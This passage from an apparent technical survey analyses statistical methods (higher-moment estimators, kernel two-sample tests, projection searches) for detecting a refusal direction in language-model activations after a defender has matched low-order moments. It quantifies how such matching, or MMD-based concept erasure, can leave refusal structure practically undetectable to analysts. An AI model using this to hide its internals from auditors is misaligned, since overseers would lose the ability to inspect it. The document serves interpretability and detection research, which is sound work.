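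An analyst does not need to store the 11.5 billion third moments of a 4,096-dimensional activation. For $n$ prompts in a slice, the inner sum equals

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b}(z_a^\top z_b)^2\, z_a z_b^\top ,$$

which requires only the inner products between prompts. Sampling error is the bigger obstacle. Luo and colleagues first compress the data to $k$ factors and prove that the third-moment method then has an error of order $k^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$ from the finite sample, compared with $k/\sqrt{n}$ for directional regression. Their proof requires the sample to grow faster than $k^3$. For 15 factors, $k^3$ is 3,375, but for 4,096 it is 69 billion. These are growth rates, so they do not give exact sample sizes, but they indicate how quickly the problem gets harder.

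Third moments are also sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, one activation seven standard deviations from the mean changes the third moment along that direction by 0.34 and the fourth by 2.4, which is about three times the difference in example B. In *Kernel dimension reduction in regression*, Fukumizu, Bach and Jordan (2009) attribute the limited practical gains from higher moments to this sensitivity.

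### Moments of the label

Yin and Cook's earlier work, from 2002, sounds similar but concerns moments of the response instead of the activation. Yin and Li (2011), in *Sufficient dimension reduction based on an ensemble of minimum average variance estimators*, describe its target as the smallest subspace that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[y^k \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[y^k \mid Px].$$

With $k=1$ this is the central mean subspace, which contains all the information in the activation about the average response. Including more values of $k$ adds information about the variance, skew and other features of the response, until the combined subspace equals the central subspace.

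For a label that is 0 or 1, however, $y^k = y$, so every value of $k$ gives the same subspace. The probability that $y=1$ determines the whole distribution of the label, so the central mean subspace equals the central subspace. Higher powers can help only with a graded response, such as a severity score whose spread depends on a direction that does not affect its average.

*Dimension reduction for the conditional kth moment via central solution space* (Dong and Yu, 2012) removed the linearity condition from estimators of this kind. *Dimension Reduction via Marginal Fourth Moments in Regression* (2004) introduced a method for finding cubic trends in the average response. When the label has two values and the lower moments match, a cubic trend amounts to a difference in third moments, so this method should also find example C and miss example B.

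### Fourth moments without the full tensor

Fourth moments do differ in example B, but a 4,096-dimensional activation has 12 trillion of them. Engineers working on independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, found a useful summary. Fourth-order blind identification (FOBI), introduced by Jean-François Cardoso in 1989, uses the matrix

$$K_y = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z\rVert^2\, z z^\top \mid y\big],$$

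which weights each activation's contribution to the covariance by its squared length. It has as many entries as a covariance matrix. Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues (2014), in *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis*, show that for $d$ independent standardised coordinates its eigenvalues are $\kappa_i + d + 2$, where the excess kurtosis $\kappa_i$ is the fourth moment of coordinate $i$ minus 3.

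For example B, write $t = v^\top z$. The squared length is $t^2$ plus the squares of the other 4,095 coordinates, which have mean 1 and are independent of $t$. The eigenvalue along $v$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[t^4] + 4{,}095\,\mathbb{E}[t^2] = 2.18 + 4{,}095 = 4{,}097.18$$

for harmful prompts and $3 + 4{,}095 = 4{,}098$ for harmless ones. All other eigenvalues are 4,098 in both groups. The hidden direction is the only one along which the two matrices differ, but the difference is just 0.02%.

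Such a small difference is hard to estimate because the other 4,095 coordinates make the squared length fluctuate by about 90 from prompt to prompt. In example B, Miettinen and colleagues' formula for the large-sample variance of the FOBI estimate gives an error variance of about $12{,}200/n$ in each coordinate perpendicular to $v$, where $n$ is the number of harmful prompts. The total over all 4,095 coordinates is about $50{,}000{,}000/n$, so the estimated direction would be mostly noise with fewer than about 50 million harmful prompts.

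FastICA searches directly for the direction $u$ whose fourth moment is furthest from 3, so noise in the other coordinates matters much less. By the corresponding formula, the total error variance is only about $13{,}000/n$, almost 4,000 times smaller than for FOBI. But this formula applies only once the analyst has found the right optimum. At a random starting direction, the fourth moment is practically 3, so the search has almost no guidance. It can also end at a false optimum. With 131,000 prompts, a direction that points straight at a single activation has a sample fourth moment of about 130, so an analyst looking for example B should search only for unusually low values.

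Joint approximate diagonalisation of eigenmatrices (JADE) avoids the random start by using all the fourth moments, arranged in $d^2$ matrices. Miettinen and colleagues call it impractical when there are many components. In 4,096 dimensions, it would need 16.8 million matrices with 16.8 million entries each.

### Invariant coordinate selection

FOBI is a special case of invariant coordinate selection, a method from a 2009 paper by Tyler and colleagues. It compares two scatter matrices, which are covariance matrices or other measures of spread that transform in the same way. *Generalized implementation of invariant coordinate selection with positive semi-definite scatter matrices* (2024) writes the comparison as

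$$V_2\, b = \rho\, V_1\, b .$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the second measure of spread along $b$ divided by the first. Applying an invertible linear map to the activations does not change these ratios, so a defender can't hide a difference that way.

If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the harmless and harmful covariance matrices, moment matching makes every ratio 1. If they are the fourth-moment matrices $K_0$ and $K_1$, example B gives a ratio of 0.9998 along $v$ and 1 elsewhere. Analysts usually apply the method without labels, taking the covariance as $V_1$ and a fourth-moment matrix as $V_2$. *Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* (2020) divides the fourth-moment matrix by $d+2$, which makes all the ratios 1 for Gaussian data. *Numerical considerations and a new implementation for ICS* (2022) describes the usual next step of discarding the components with equal ratios as noise. Non-Gaussian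 directions unrelated to refusal also survive this step, so the analyst has to check each remaining direction against the labels.

When the harmful group contains clusters, invariant coordinate selection can sometimes separate them without labels, because for certain mixtures of elliptical distributions the components with the largest or smallest ratios span the subspace that best separates the clusters. In example B, that subspace is the line through $v$, so the method could find the direction that SIR found only with category labels. But SIR needs only about 10,000 labelled prompts per category for a fairly accurate estimate, while FOBI needs tens of millions of unlabelled ones.

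The fourth-moment matrix also misses some differences entirely. In example C both groups have a fourth moment of 48, so $K_0$ and $K_1$ are equal. The direction still stands out within either group, because 48 is far from the Gaussian value of 3, and plotting both groups along it would show the difference. A harder case is a variant of example B in which the two harmful clusters contain 21% and 79% of the prompts. If the overall mean is still 0, the overall variance 1 and the variance within each cluster 0.36, the fourth moment is almost exactly 3, so FOBI fails. The third-moment method still works, because the third moment is about 0.72 in size.

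Neither method detects the difference in the following example. Two coordinates are standard Gaussian in the harmless group. In the harmful group, the points have the same distribution of distances from the origin but lie only on the two diagonal lines, with each of the four arms equally likely, so they form a cross instead of a round cloud. The two groups have the same means, covariances and third moments. They also have the same matrix $K_y$, because summing over squared lengths removes the difference between the diagonals and the axes. The full set of fourth moments differs, since the fourth moment along each axis is 2 in the harmful group and 3 in the harmless one.

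| Difference between the groups | Comparing third moments | Comparing fourth-moment matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Example B | Misses it | Finds it |
| Example C | Finds it | Misses it |
| Harmful clusters of 21% and 79% | Finds it | Misses it |
| Cross and round cloud | Misses it | Misses it |

### Recovering the whole central subspace

Statisticians call a method exhaustive if it recovers the whole central subspace. Moment-based methods are exhaustive only when every direction in the subspace affects the moments they use. To avoid this restriction, a method has to work directly with the condition that defines the central subspace, which is that the label is independent of the activation given $B^\top x$.

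Kernel dimension reduction, the method of Fukumizu and colleagues, turns this definition into a prediction problem. For a label that is 0 or 1, it amounts to choosing the orthonormal matrix $B$ that minimises

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(B^\top x))^2\big],$$

where $f$ can be almost any function. No choice of $B$ can beat prediction from the full activation, and $B$ equals it exactly when $B^\top x$ contains all the information about the label. On a sample of $n$ prompts, the method minimises

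$$\operatorname{Tr}\big[G_Y\,(G_X^B + n\varepsilon I)^{-1}\big].$$

The entries of $G_X^B$ measure how similar each pair of prompts is after projection, the entries of $G_Y$ measure how similar their labels are, and $\varepsilon$ limits overfitting.

The theory requires a similarity function, or kernel, that can distinguish any two distributions, such as the Gaussian kernel. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on this property too. The activations do not have to be Gaussian or elliptical. Fukumizu and colleagues also assume some continuity and that $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under these conditions, the estimate converges to a subspace that carries all the information about the label, if the analyst has chosen the right number of dimensions. They do not prove a rate of convergence for the subspace or give a procedure for choosing its dimension.

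In Example B, even the exact hidden direction barely improves the criterion. For groups of equal size, a constant prediction has a squared error of 0.250, and the best prediction from that direction has an error of 0.245. Along a direction whose cosine with $v$ is $c$, the improvement shrinks roughly as $c^8$ when $c$ is small. For a typical random direction $c$ is 1/64, so the criterion is practically flat almost everywhere. It is also not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck. Fukumizu and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a wide kernel and gradually narrowing it, since a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one. But a wide kernel responds mainly to low-order moments, which the defence has equalised. *Gradient-based kernel dimension reduction for supervised learning* (2011) instead averages matrices computed from estimated gradients.

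### Ensembles of gradient estimates

Minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2002, also relies on gradients. If the probability that a prompt is harmful depends on $x$ only through $B^\top x$, the gradient of that probability lies in the span of $B$. MAVE fits a linear regression around each data point, giving nearby points more weight, and searches for one subspace that contains all the slopes. In example B, every slope is a multiple of $v$. The slopes on the two sides of the origin have opposite signs, so they cancel in an average, but their outer products do not.

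MAVE recovers only directions that affect the average response. Yin and Li therefore apply it to many transformations $f(y)$ of the response, such as sines and cosines of different frequencies, and combine the results. They prove that a finite number of randomly chosen transformations is enough, with probability one. For a two-valued label, every transformation is a constant plus a multiple of $y$, so plain MAVE already targets the whole central subspace. Combining transformations becomes useful when the analyst replaces the label with a graded refusal score.

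Yin and Li assume that $x$ has bounded support and a smooth density, that the distribution of the response varies smoothly with the projected data, and that no other subspace fits equally well. If the central subspace has at most three dimensions, the error of the refined version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. With ten dimensions the rate is close to $n^{-2/7}$, and halving the error takes about 11 times as much data.

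These rates depend on the dimension of the central subspace and not on the width of the activation. But the refined version needs a good first estimate, which comes from smoothing in the full space, even if the refusal subspace has only one or two dimensions. Yin and Li set the initial width of the neighbourhood in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. For $d = 4{,}096$, halving the neighbourhood's width would require multiplying the sample size by $2^{4100}$. In a standard Gaussian of this dimension, almost all pairs of points are also about the same distance apart, 90.5 give or take 1, so there are no near neighbours to average over.

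### Tests with 20 variables and activations with thousands

Fukumizu and colleagues ran simulations with four and ten variables and up to 500 samples. In one where only the variance of the response depended on the data, the average distance between the estimated and true subspaces was 0.17 to 0.18 for kernel dimension reduction and 0.30 to 0.57 for SAVE. They also tested the methods on distinguishing 100 genuine from 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes by six measurements. Kernel dimension reduction separated the two classes clearly, while SAVE left one genuine note close to the boundary.

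Yin and Li ran tests with 6, 10 or 20 variables and 100 to 500 samples. In a simulation with three relevant directions and 400 samples, the error of their best ensemble rose from 0.39 with 10 variables to 0.64 with 20, on a scale where 1 means the estimate misses at least one direction completely. The narrowest language model in *MANCE* has 896-dimensional activations, about 45 times as many variables as the largest of these tests.

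*Adjusting inverse regression for predictors with clustered distribution* (2023) notes that high-dimensional work on sufficient dimension reduction often assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of the original variables matter. *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025) adds sparsity to invariant coordinate selection by limiting the number of non-zero coefficients in each direction. Sparsity would make the search much easier, but a defender can remove it by rotating the activations. The random direction $v$ in example B involves all 4,096 coordinates.

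Reducing the dimension before the search would help more. Suppose the analyst has a ten-dimensional subspace that contains $v$, perhaps from comparing categories of harmful prompts or from an earlier, undefended version of the model. Within that subspace, the total error variance of FOBI in example B falls from $50{,}000{,}000/n$ to about $324/n$. With about 3,000 harmful prompts, the estimate would then be within roughly 18° of the hidden direction.

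## Kernel two-sample tests and the search for a direction

Before estimating a hidden direction, an analyst can address the simpler question of whether harmful and harmless activations have the same distribution. A two-sample test does this using samples from each. Kernel tests can in principle detect any difference, but they lose sensitivity quickly as the dimension grows, and a positive result does not identify a direction.

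### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare two groups by finding a smooth function whose average differs between them as much as possible. A kernel $k(x,x')$, which scores how similar two activations are, defines a family of functions and a norm $\lVert f\rVert$ that limits how sharply they can vary. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference in averages among functions with norm at most 1:

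$$\mathrm{MMD} = \max_{\lVert f\rVert\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid y=0]\big).$$

Computing it takes no search over functions. If $x, x'$ are independent harmful activations and $w, w'$ independent harmless ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,w).$$

MMD is therefore large when activations resemble others from their own group more than they resemble those from the other group. With $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless prompts, an unbiased estimate is

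$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(w_i,w_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,w_j).$$

The estimate can be slightly negative by chance, and its cost grows with the square of the number of prompts.

To decide whether a positive value is meaningful, the analyst can pool the prompts, shuffle the labels and recompute the estimate many times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the analyst concludes that the distributions differ at the 5% level. As *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains, this procedure controls the false alarm rate exactly, because when the distributions are the same, the true labelling is no more likely than any other to give an extreme value.

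### Characteristic kernels

Whether MMD can detect anything after moment matching depends on the kernel. For the polynomial kernel $(1+x^\top x')^2$, expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2+\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[xx^\top\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[xx^\top\mid y=0]\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

Both terms are exactly zero when the means and covariances match. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that this kernel retains only the first two moments. Gretton and colleagues warn of the same limitation for distributions with equal means and variances but different fourth moments.

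A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

is characteristic for every bandwidth $\ell>0$. So MMD with this kernel is positive in examples B and C, and with enough prompts a permutation test will detect the difference.

The guarantee does not establish how many prompts are enough. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) points out that the characteristic property concerns only an MMD of exactly zero, not small values. Gretton and colleagues note that no test can have guaranteed performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

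### How the signal shrinks with dimension

Example B, hidden along a direction $v$ in $d$ dimensions, shows how small the value can be. The Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per coordinate. A common way to choose the bandwidth, the median heuristic, sets it near the median distance between activations, so $\ell^2$ is of order $d$. Take $\ell^2=d$. The coordinates perpendicular to $v$ have the same distribution in both groups, and together they multiply the result by

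$$\left(1+\frac{2}{d}\right)^{-(d-1)/2}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37 .$$

Along $v$, let $s$ and $t$ be the coordinates of two activations. The kernel expands as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-t)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)=\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^m}{m!}\,\frac{(s-t)^{2m}}{(2\ell^2)^m}.$$

Each product $s^a t^b$ in this series adds to $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ in proportion to the difference in $a$-th moments times the difference in $b$-th moments. In example B the first three moments match, so the first product to survive is $s^4t^4$. It first appears at $m=4$, with coefficient $70/(384\,\ell^8)$. Since the fourth moments differ by 0.82,

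$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx 0.37\times\frac{70}{384}\times\frac{0.82^2}{d^4}\approx\frac{0.045}{d^4}.$$

For $d=4{,}096$ this is about $1.6\times10^{-16}$. When the groups are identical, the estimate has a standard deviation of about $1.04/(n\sqrt d)$ with $n$ prompts per group. With 10,000 prompts per group, this noise is ten billion times larger than the signal.

An analyst who knew $v$ could apply the same test to the single coordinate $v^\top x$. With a bandwidth of 0.5, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.0090, and the noise with 1,000 prompts per group is about 0.0009. The same bandwidth fails in the full space, where two activations are typically 90.5 apart and their similarity would be below $10^{-7000}$.

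The same calculation applies to other differences along one hidden direction. The last column of the table gives the number of prompts per group at which signal and noise are equal in 4,096 dimensions. A reliable test needs a few times that many.

| Difference along the hidden direction | $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ shrinks as | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| Means one standard deviation apart | $1/d$ | 180 |
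| Variances of 1 and 3 | $1/d^2$ | 250,000 |
| Example C (third moments differ) | $1/d^3$ | 39 million |
| Example B (fourth moments differ) | $1/d^4$ | 100 trillion |

The entry for example C is striking because a threshold along that direction classifies 98% of activations correctly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) erases concepts by minimising MMD. A defender who did the same for refusal could reach an MMD indistinguishable from zero while leaving a difference as large as the one in example C.

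A lemma in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for kernels that depend only on $x-x'$, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is a weighted average, over vectors $\omega$, of the squared difference between the groups' averages of $e^{i\omega^\top x}$. For the Gaussian kernel the weights are themselves Gaussian, so nearly all the weight falls on vectors almost perpendicular to $v$. Computing MMD in the full space is therefore much like testing along random lines, where example B is almost undetectable.

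A different kernel can help, but the problem remains hard. With the degree-four kernel $(1+x^\top x')^4$, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ in example B is 0.67 in any dimension, but the noise grows as $d^2$. Signal and noise are equal at about 700 million prompts per group. Whether any fast method could work with far fewer prompts is a question about computational lower bounds.

### The loss of power in high dimensions

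Reddi and colleagues argue that kernel tests can lose power, the probability of detecting a real difference, as the dimension grows. The belief that they keep their power came partly from a true result, that the error in estimating MMD shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the dimension. But if the true MMD shrinks as the dimension grows, an equally accurate estimate becomes harder to distinguish from zero.

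The rest came from the choice of test cases. Some earlier simulations shifted the mean of every coordinate, so each added dimension also added evidence. Reddi and colleagues proposed holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension grows, which keeps the information available to a test fixed. In two of their experiments, the distributions differed in a single coordinate, which had a shifted mean in one experiment and a variance of 4 instead of 1 in the other. Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, from far below the median heuristic to far above it.

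For the shifted mean, the median heuristic gave the highest power. For Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, the heuristic made MMD exponentially small in $d$ and much wider bandwidths worked better, so no single rule for choosing the bandwidth is safe.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out which moments such tests can detect as the total number of samples $N$ grows with the dimension $d$. If $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the test detects only differences in means and total variance. If $N$ grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, the test detects differences in means and covariances but not in higher moments. Detecting differences beyond the fourth moment requires $N$ to grow at least as fast as $d^{7/2}$. For $d=4{,}096$, $d^{3/2}$ is about 262,000 and $d^{7/2}$ is about 4.4 trillion. These are growth rates, not exact requirements, but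 they suggest that a standard kernel test on a few thousand prompts would do little better than chance once the means and covariances match.

These rates allow the difference to be spread over all coordinates, which is the most favourable case for the test. If all 4,096 independent coordinates followed example B, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ would shrink only as $1/d^2$, but the signal would still not equal the noise until each group had about 70 million prompts. The sum of the coordinates' fourth powers, computed on a single prompt, would separate the groups by more than five standard deviations. The kernel test can therefore have almost no power even when the groups are very easy to tell apart.

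Yan and Zhang found the same thing in a simulation that compared 50 independent Gaussian coordinates with 50 Poisson coordinates of equal mean and variance. Poisson variables take only whole numbers and Gaussian ones almost never do, so one coordinate of one sample is enough to identify the group. Yet at sample sizes small relative to $d^{3/2}$, the kernel test detected the difference barely more often than its false-alarm rate.

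The theory assumes that variance is spread over a number of directions comparable to $d$. Language-model activations do not fit this assumption, because their effective dimension can be as low as 8 to 15. Distances between such activations depend mostly on the few dominant directions, so the test could work well for a difference that lies among them. It would do worse for a difference along a low-variance direction, such as the one OLMo-3 uses for refusal. Rescaling all directions to variance 1 removes that disadvantage but raises the effective dimension to the full 4,096.

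Analysts can also learn the kernel from data. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) chooses the kernel that maximises estimated $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ divided by its standard deviation, which also maximises the test's power when samples are large. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) extends this to kernels computed by neural networks and reports more power than tests based on a trained classifier's accuracy. In example B, a very good kernel would compare only $u^\top x$ with $u^\top x'$ for some direction $u$ close to $v$, so learning that kernel amounts to finding the hidden direction.

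### Functions that separate the groups

The function that attains the maximum in the definition of MMD already says more than yes or no. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function, and up to scale it is

$$f^*(t)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,t)\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[k(x,t)\mid y=0].$$

After smoothing by the kernel, the witness function is positive where harmful activations are more common and negative where harmless ones are. One illustration uses 20,000 samples from a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal mean and variance. The function has one sign at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and the opposite sign in between.

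The witness function is easy to compute but depends on the whole activation. To obtain a direction, the analyst can calculate its gradient at many activations and find the axis along which the gradients are largest. With unlimited data, this axis is $v$ in example B. But with 10,000 prompts per group and $\ell^2=d$, the true witness function is about two billionths at a typical activation, while sampling noise is about 0.0001. Yan and Zhang observe that kernel methods behave almost linearly when the dimension is large relative to the sample size. Much of the estimated gradient would therefore follow the chance difference between the two sample means.

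Kernel Fisher discriminant analysis also takes the spread within each group into account. It solves

$$\max_f\ \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid y=0]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid y=1)+\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid y=0)+\varepsilon\lVert f\rVert^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits overfitting. Harchaoui, Bach and Moulines turned it into a two-sample test. There are no false optima, because the best function comes from a system of linear equations with one unknown per prompt, though the cost of solving it directly grows with the cube of their number. With a linear kernel the method returns a regularised version of the whitened mean difference. After moment matching, the numerator is zero for linear and degree-two kernels.

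With a richer kernel, dividing by the variance gives more weight to functions that MMD largely ignores, including those that depend on fourth moments. But the analyst then has to estimate how these functions vary. With 20,000 prompts, the data determine at most 20,000 combinations of the 12 trillion fourth-order products, so the result would depend heavily on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

### Searching over projections

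Other methods search for a direction explicitly. Mueller and Jaakkola (2015), in *Principal Differences Analysis*, choose the unit vector that maximises a distance between the projected groups:

$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1} D\big(u^\top x,\;u^\top w\big).$$

Any $D$ that is zero only for identical distributions works, because two different distributions must differ along some line. One such $D$ is the squared Wasserstein distance, which on a line is the average squared gap between matching quantiles. This distance is about 0.014 along $v$ in example B.

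For two samples of equal size, sorting the projected values and pairing them in order gives the distance. The pairing changes with $u$, so the objective can have many local maxima. In a three-dimensional example with 1,000 points per group, gradient ascent from a random start stopped well short of the best direction. The problem is worse in 4,096 dimensions, where a random $u$ usually has a small cosine $c$ with $v$. The projected densities in example B then differ by order $c^4$, so the squared distance is practically flat around the starting point.

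To avoid bad starting points, Mueller and Jaakkola make the problem convex by allowing any positive semidefinite matrix $B$ of trace 1 in place of $uu^\top$. They then start the original search from the leading eigenvector of the solution. One iteration of their convex solver takes time proportional to $d^3n^2$, compared with $dn\log n$ for the original search. With $d=4{,}096$ and $n=10{,}000$, the convex solver needs on the order of $10^{18}$ operations per iteration.

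The relaxation is exact when the distance along one direction is as large as the distance in the whole space. With unlimited data, the hidden-direction version of example B meets this condition, so the convex problem would return $v$. In a finite sample, however, even the closest activations are far apart in 4,096 dimensions. With 10,000 prompts per group, the uninformative choice $B=I/d$ scores close to 2, compared with 0.014 for $vv^\top$.

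Mueller and Jaakkola also give a sparse version, which uses only some of the original variables. They tested it on an artificial dataset with 500 variables, 20 of them relevant, and 1,000 points per class. Five of the relevant variables place points on the corners of a hypercube, so telling the classes apart requires combinations of variables. With its penalty chosen by cross-validation, the method selected 46 variables, 17 of them relevant. In another analysis, they compared cells from two regions of the mouse brain after matching each gene's mean and variance across the two groups. The method still selected genes with known roles in signalling and regulation. Covariances between genes could still differ, so this is weaker matching than a defender would use.

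Deshpande and colleagues proposed a similar objective in 2019, the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) extends the definition to other distances and notes that the maximum generally has no exact solution, so it is usually approximated by gradient ascent on the unit sphere. The distance can also be MMD. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020), which uses the same idea to compare data with a model, reports that performance depends crucially on finding the best direction.

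Wang, Boedihardjo and Xie (2024), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, search over nonlinear functions instead of directions:

$$\max_{\lVert f\rVert\le 1} W_2\big(f(x),\,f(w)\big),$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance without the square. MMD compares only the averages of $f$ in the two groups, whereas this distance compares the whole distributions of its values. With the kernel $x^\top x'$ it reduces to the max-sliced distance and returns a direction. With a Gaussian kernel it returns a curved function, which can separate an inner ring of points from an outer one where no single direction does so well.

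Wang and colleagues prove that computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also give a convex relaxation that takes time roughly proportional to $n^2$. The relaxed value is never too low, but their proof only limits the overestimate to a factor proportional to $n^4$. In their experiments, the relaxation gave better and more stable results than a local search.

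They also prove that the estimate exceeds the true distance by at most an amount proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. This bound has no explicit dependence on dimension, but for the linear kernel it is proportional to the length of the longest activation, which is at least about 64 for standardised activations in 4,096 dimensions. At the 5% level with 10,000 prompts per group, the linear-kernel test's threshold would be at least 75, while the true distance in example B is 0.12. With a Gaussian kernel, the threshold is at least 1.18, and the distance cannot exceed 1.41.

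Wang and colleagues ran simulations with tests that held the false alarm rate to 5%. The linear max-sliced test had the highest power when two Gaussians differed only in covariance, while the nonlinear version did best on Gaussian mixtures and two image datasets.

### Overfitting and the held-out test

A search over directions will find a difference in any finite sample, even when both groups come from the same distribution. Suppose both come from a standard Gaussian in $d=4{,}096$ dimensions, with $n=10{,}000$ prompts each. Along the line through the two sample means, the squared Wasserstein distance is at least $2d/n=0.82$. The true direction in example B scores 0.014, so the search would return the spurious direction instead. The difference in sample means alone would exceed the true direction's score until each group had more than half a million prompts. Centring both samples first removes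 that difference, but some direction will still have much more variance in one sample than in the other, which contributes about $d/n=0.41$ to the squared distance.

Mueller and Jaakkola's theorems show the same asymmetry. If some direction has a true distance of $\Delta$, the best sample distance is unlikely to fall much below $\Delta$, and the number of dimensions does not enter that bound directly. The bound on false discoveries is much weaker. Suppose the distributions are identical and lie in a ball of radius $R$, and let $p$ be the probability that the search reports a distance of at least $\epsilon$. Then

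$$\log p \;\le\; a + d\,\log\frac{R^2+\epsilon}{\epsilon} - b\,n\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{R^2}\Big)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The middle term grows in proportion to $d$, so $n$ has to grow at least as fast to offset it.

Significance tests can make the problem worse if the analyst runs them on the same prompts used to choose the direction. Along the line through the sample means, the gap is $\sqrt{2d/n}$ and its usual standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the gap appears to be $\sqrt d=64$ standard errors from zero, however many prompts there are. Shuffling the labels while keeping the direction fixed does not correct this, because the analyst used the true labels to choose it.

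The usual safeguard is to choose the direction or kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest, as *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* recommends. A spurious direction then has no advantage in the test, because the held-out prompts weren't used to choose it. Mueller and Jaakkola instead repeat the entire search, including the choice of penalty, for every shuffle of the labels. This uses all the data for both the search and the test, but multiplies the computation by the number of shuffles, which was 100 in their simulations.

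Splitting works only if the two parts are independent. Many collections of harmful prompts contain rewordings of the same request, so an analyst should keep each set of rewordings on one side of the split. Testing many candidate directions on the same held-out prompts also brings back the overfitting, unless the analyst corrects for the number of attempts.

A negative result on held-out prompts is weak evidence for the defender. In example B, a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to $v$ is an excellent estimate for a search in 4,096 dimensions. But the fourth moments of the two groups differ by only 0.05 along that direction, while the standard error with 10,000 held-out prompts per group is about 0.14. The analyst would probably discard the direction, even though a further search starting from it could find $v$.

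## Image classes with equal means and covariances

An analyst can train a neural network on the matched data and see whether it learns the labels, instead of running a kernel test or searching over projections. In 2025, Quirke and Belrose gave every class in an image dataset the same mean and covariance, then trained several kinds of network to classify the edited images. This is the closest direct experiment on learning after both moments match. Simple networks learned much more slowly. Two modern architectures eventually reached a lower loss than on the original images, apparently because the edit had added class information to each image.

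### The order in which networks learn statistics

The experiment builds on evidence that networks learn low-order statistics first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) replaced each class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with samples from a Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance. For about the first 50 training steps, a ResNet18 (a standard image network) trained on these samples classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on the photographs. The network trained on photographs then became more accurate than the other, so it must have begun to use higher moments.

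Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on edited ones. They edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, and counted how often a network assigned them to the second class, which random guessing would do 10% of the time. A ConvNeXt model, a modern convolutional network, did so more than 40% of the time after about 1,000 training steps. By the end of training, this rate had often fallen below 10%, so the trained networks relied mainly on other features.

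Their explanation starts from a Taylor expansion of the loss around the mean input. In one dimension it is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \cdots$$

The factorials in the denominators make high-order terms small at first. Training then changes the derivatives, and Belrose and colleagues expect, on heuristic grounds, that the second-order term will become important before the third, and so on. They also found a similar order in language models, which learned the frequencies of single tokens before those of token pairs. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), Bardone, Merger and Goldt found that an image generator used only means and covariances for about its first 1,000 steps.

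The cause may lie partly in the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, suggests that networks may prefer patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that low-order statistics happen to explain many of those patterns. Quirke and Belrose set out to test a prediction that follows from either explanation, that removing low-order differences between classes should slow learning.

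### What equal moments rule out

Quirke and Belrose first proved which classifiers the edit would defeat. Let $\eta(x)$ be a vector with one score per class, where each score is a polynomial of degree at most $N$ in the coordinates of $x$. Their first theorem is the condition given earlier: if all classes have the same moments up to order $N$ and the loss $L(\eta, y)$ is convex in the scores, no such polynomial beats the best constant. The proof applies Jensen's inequality within each class:

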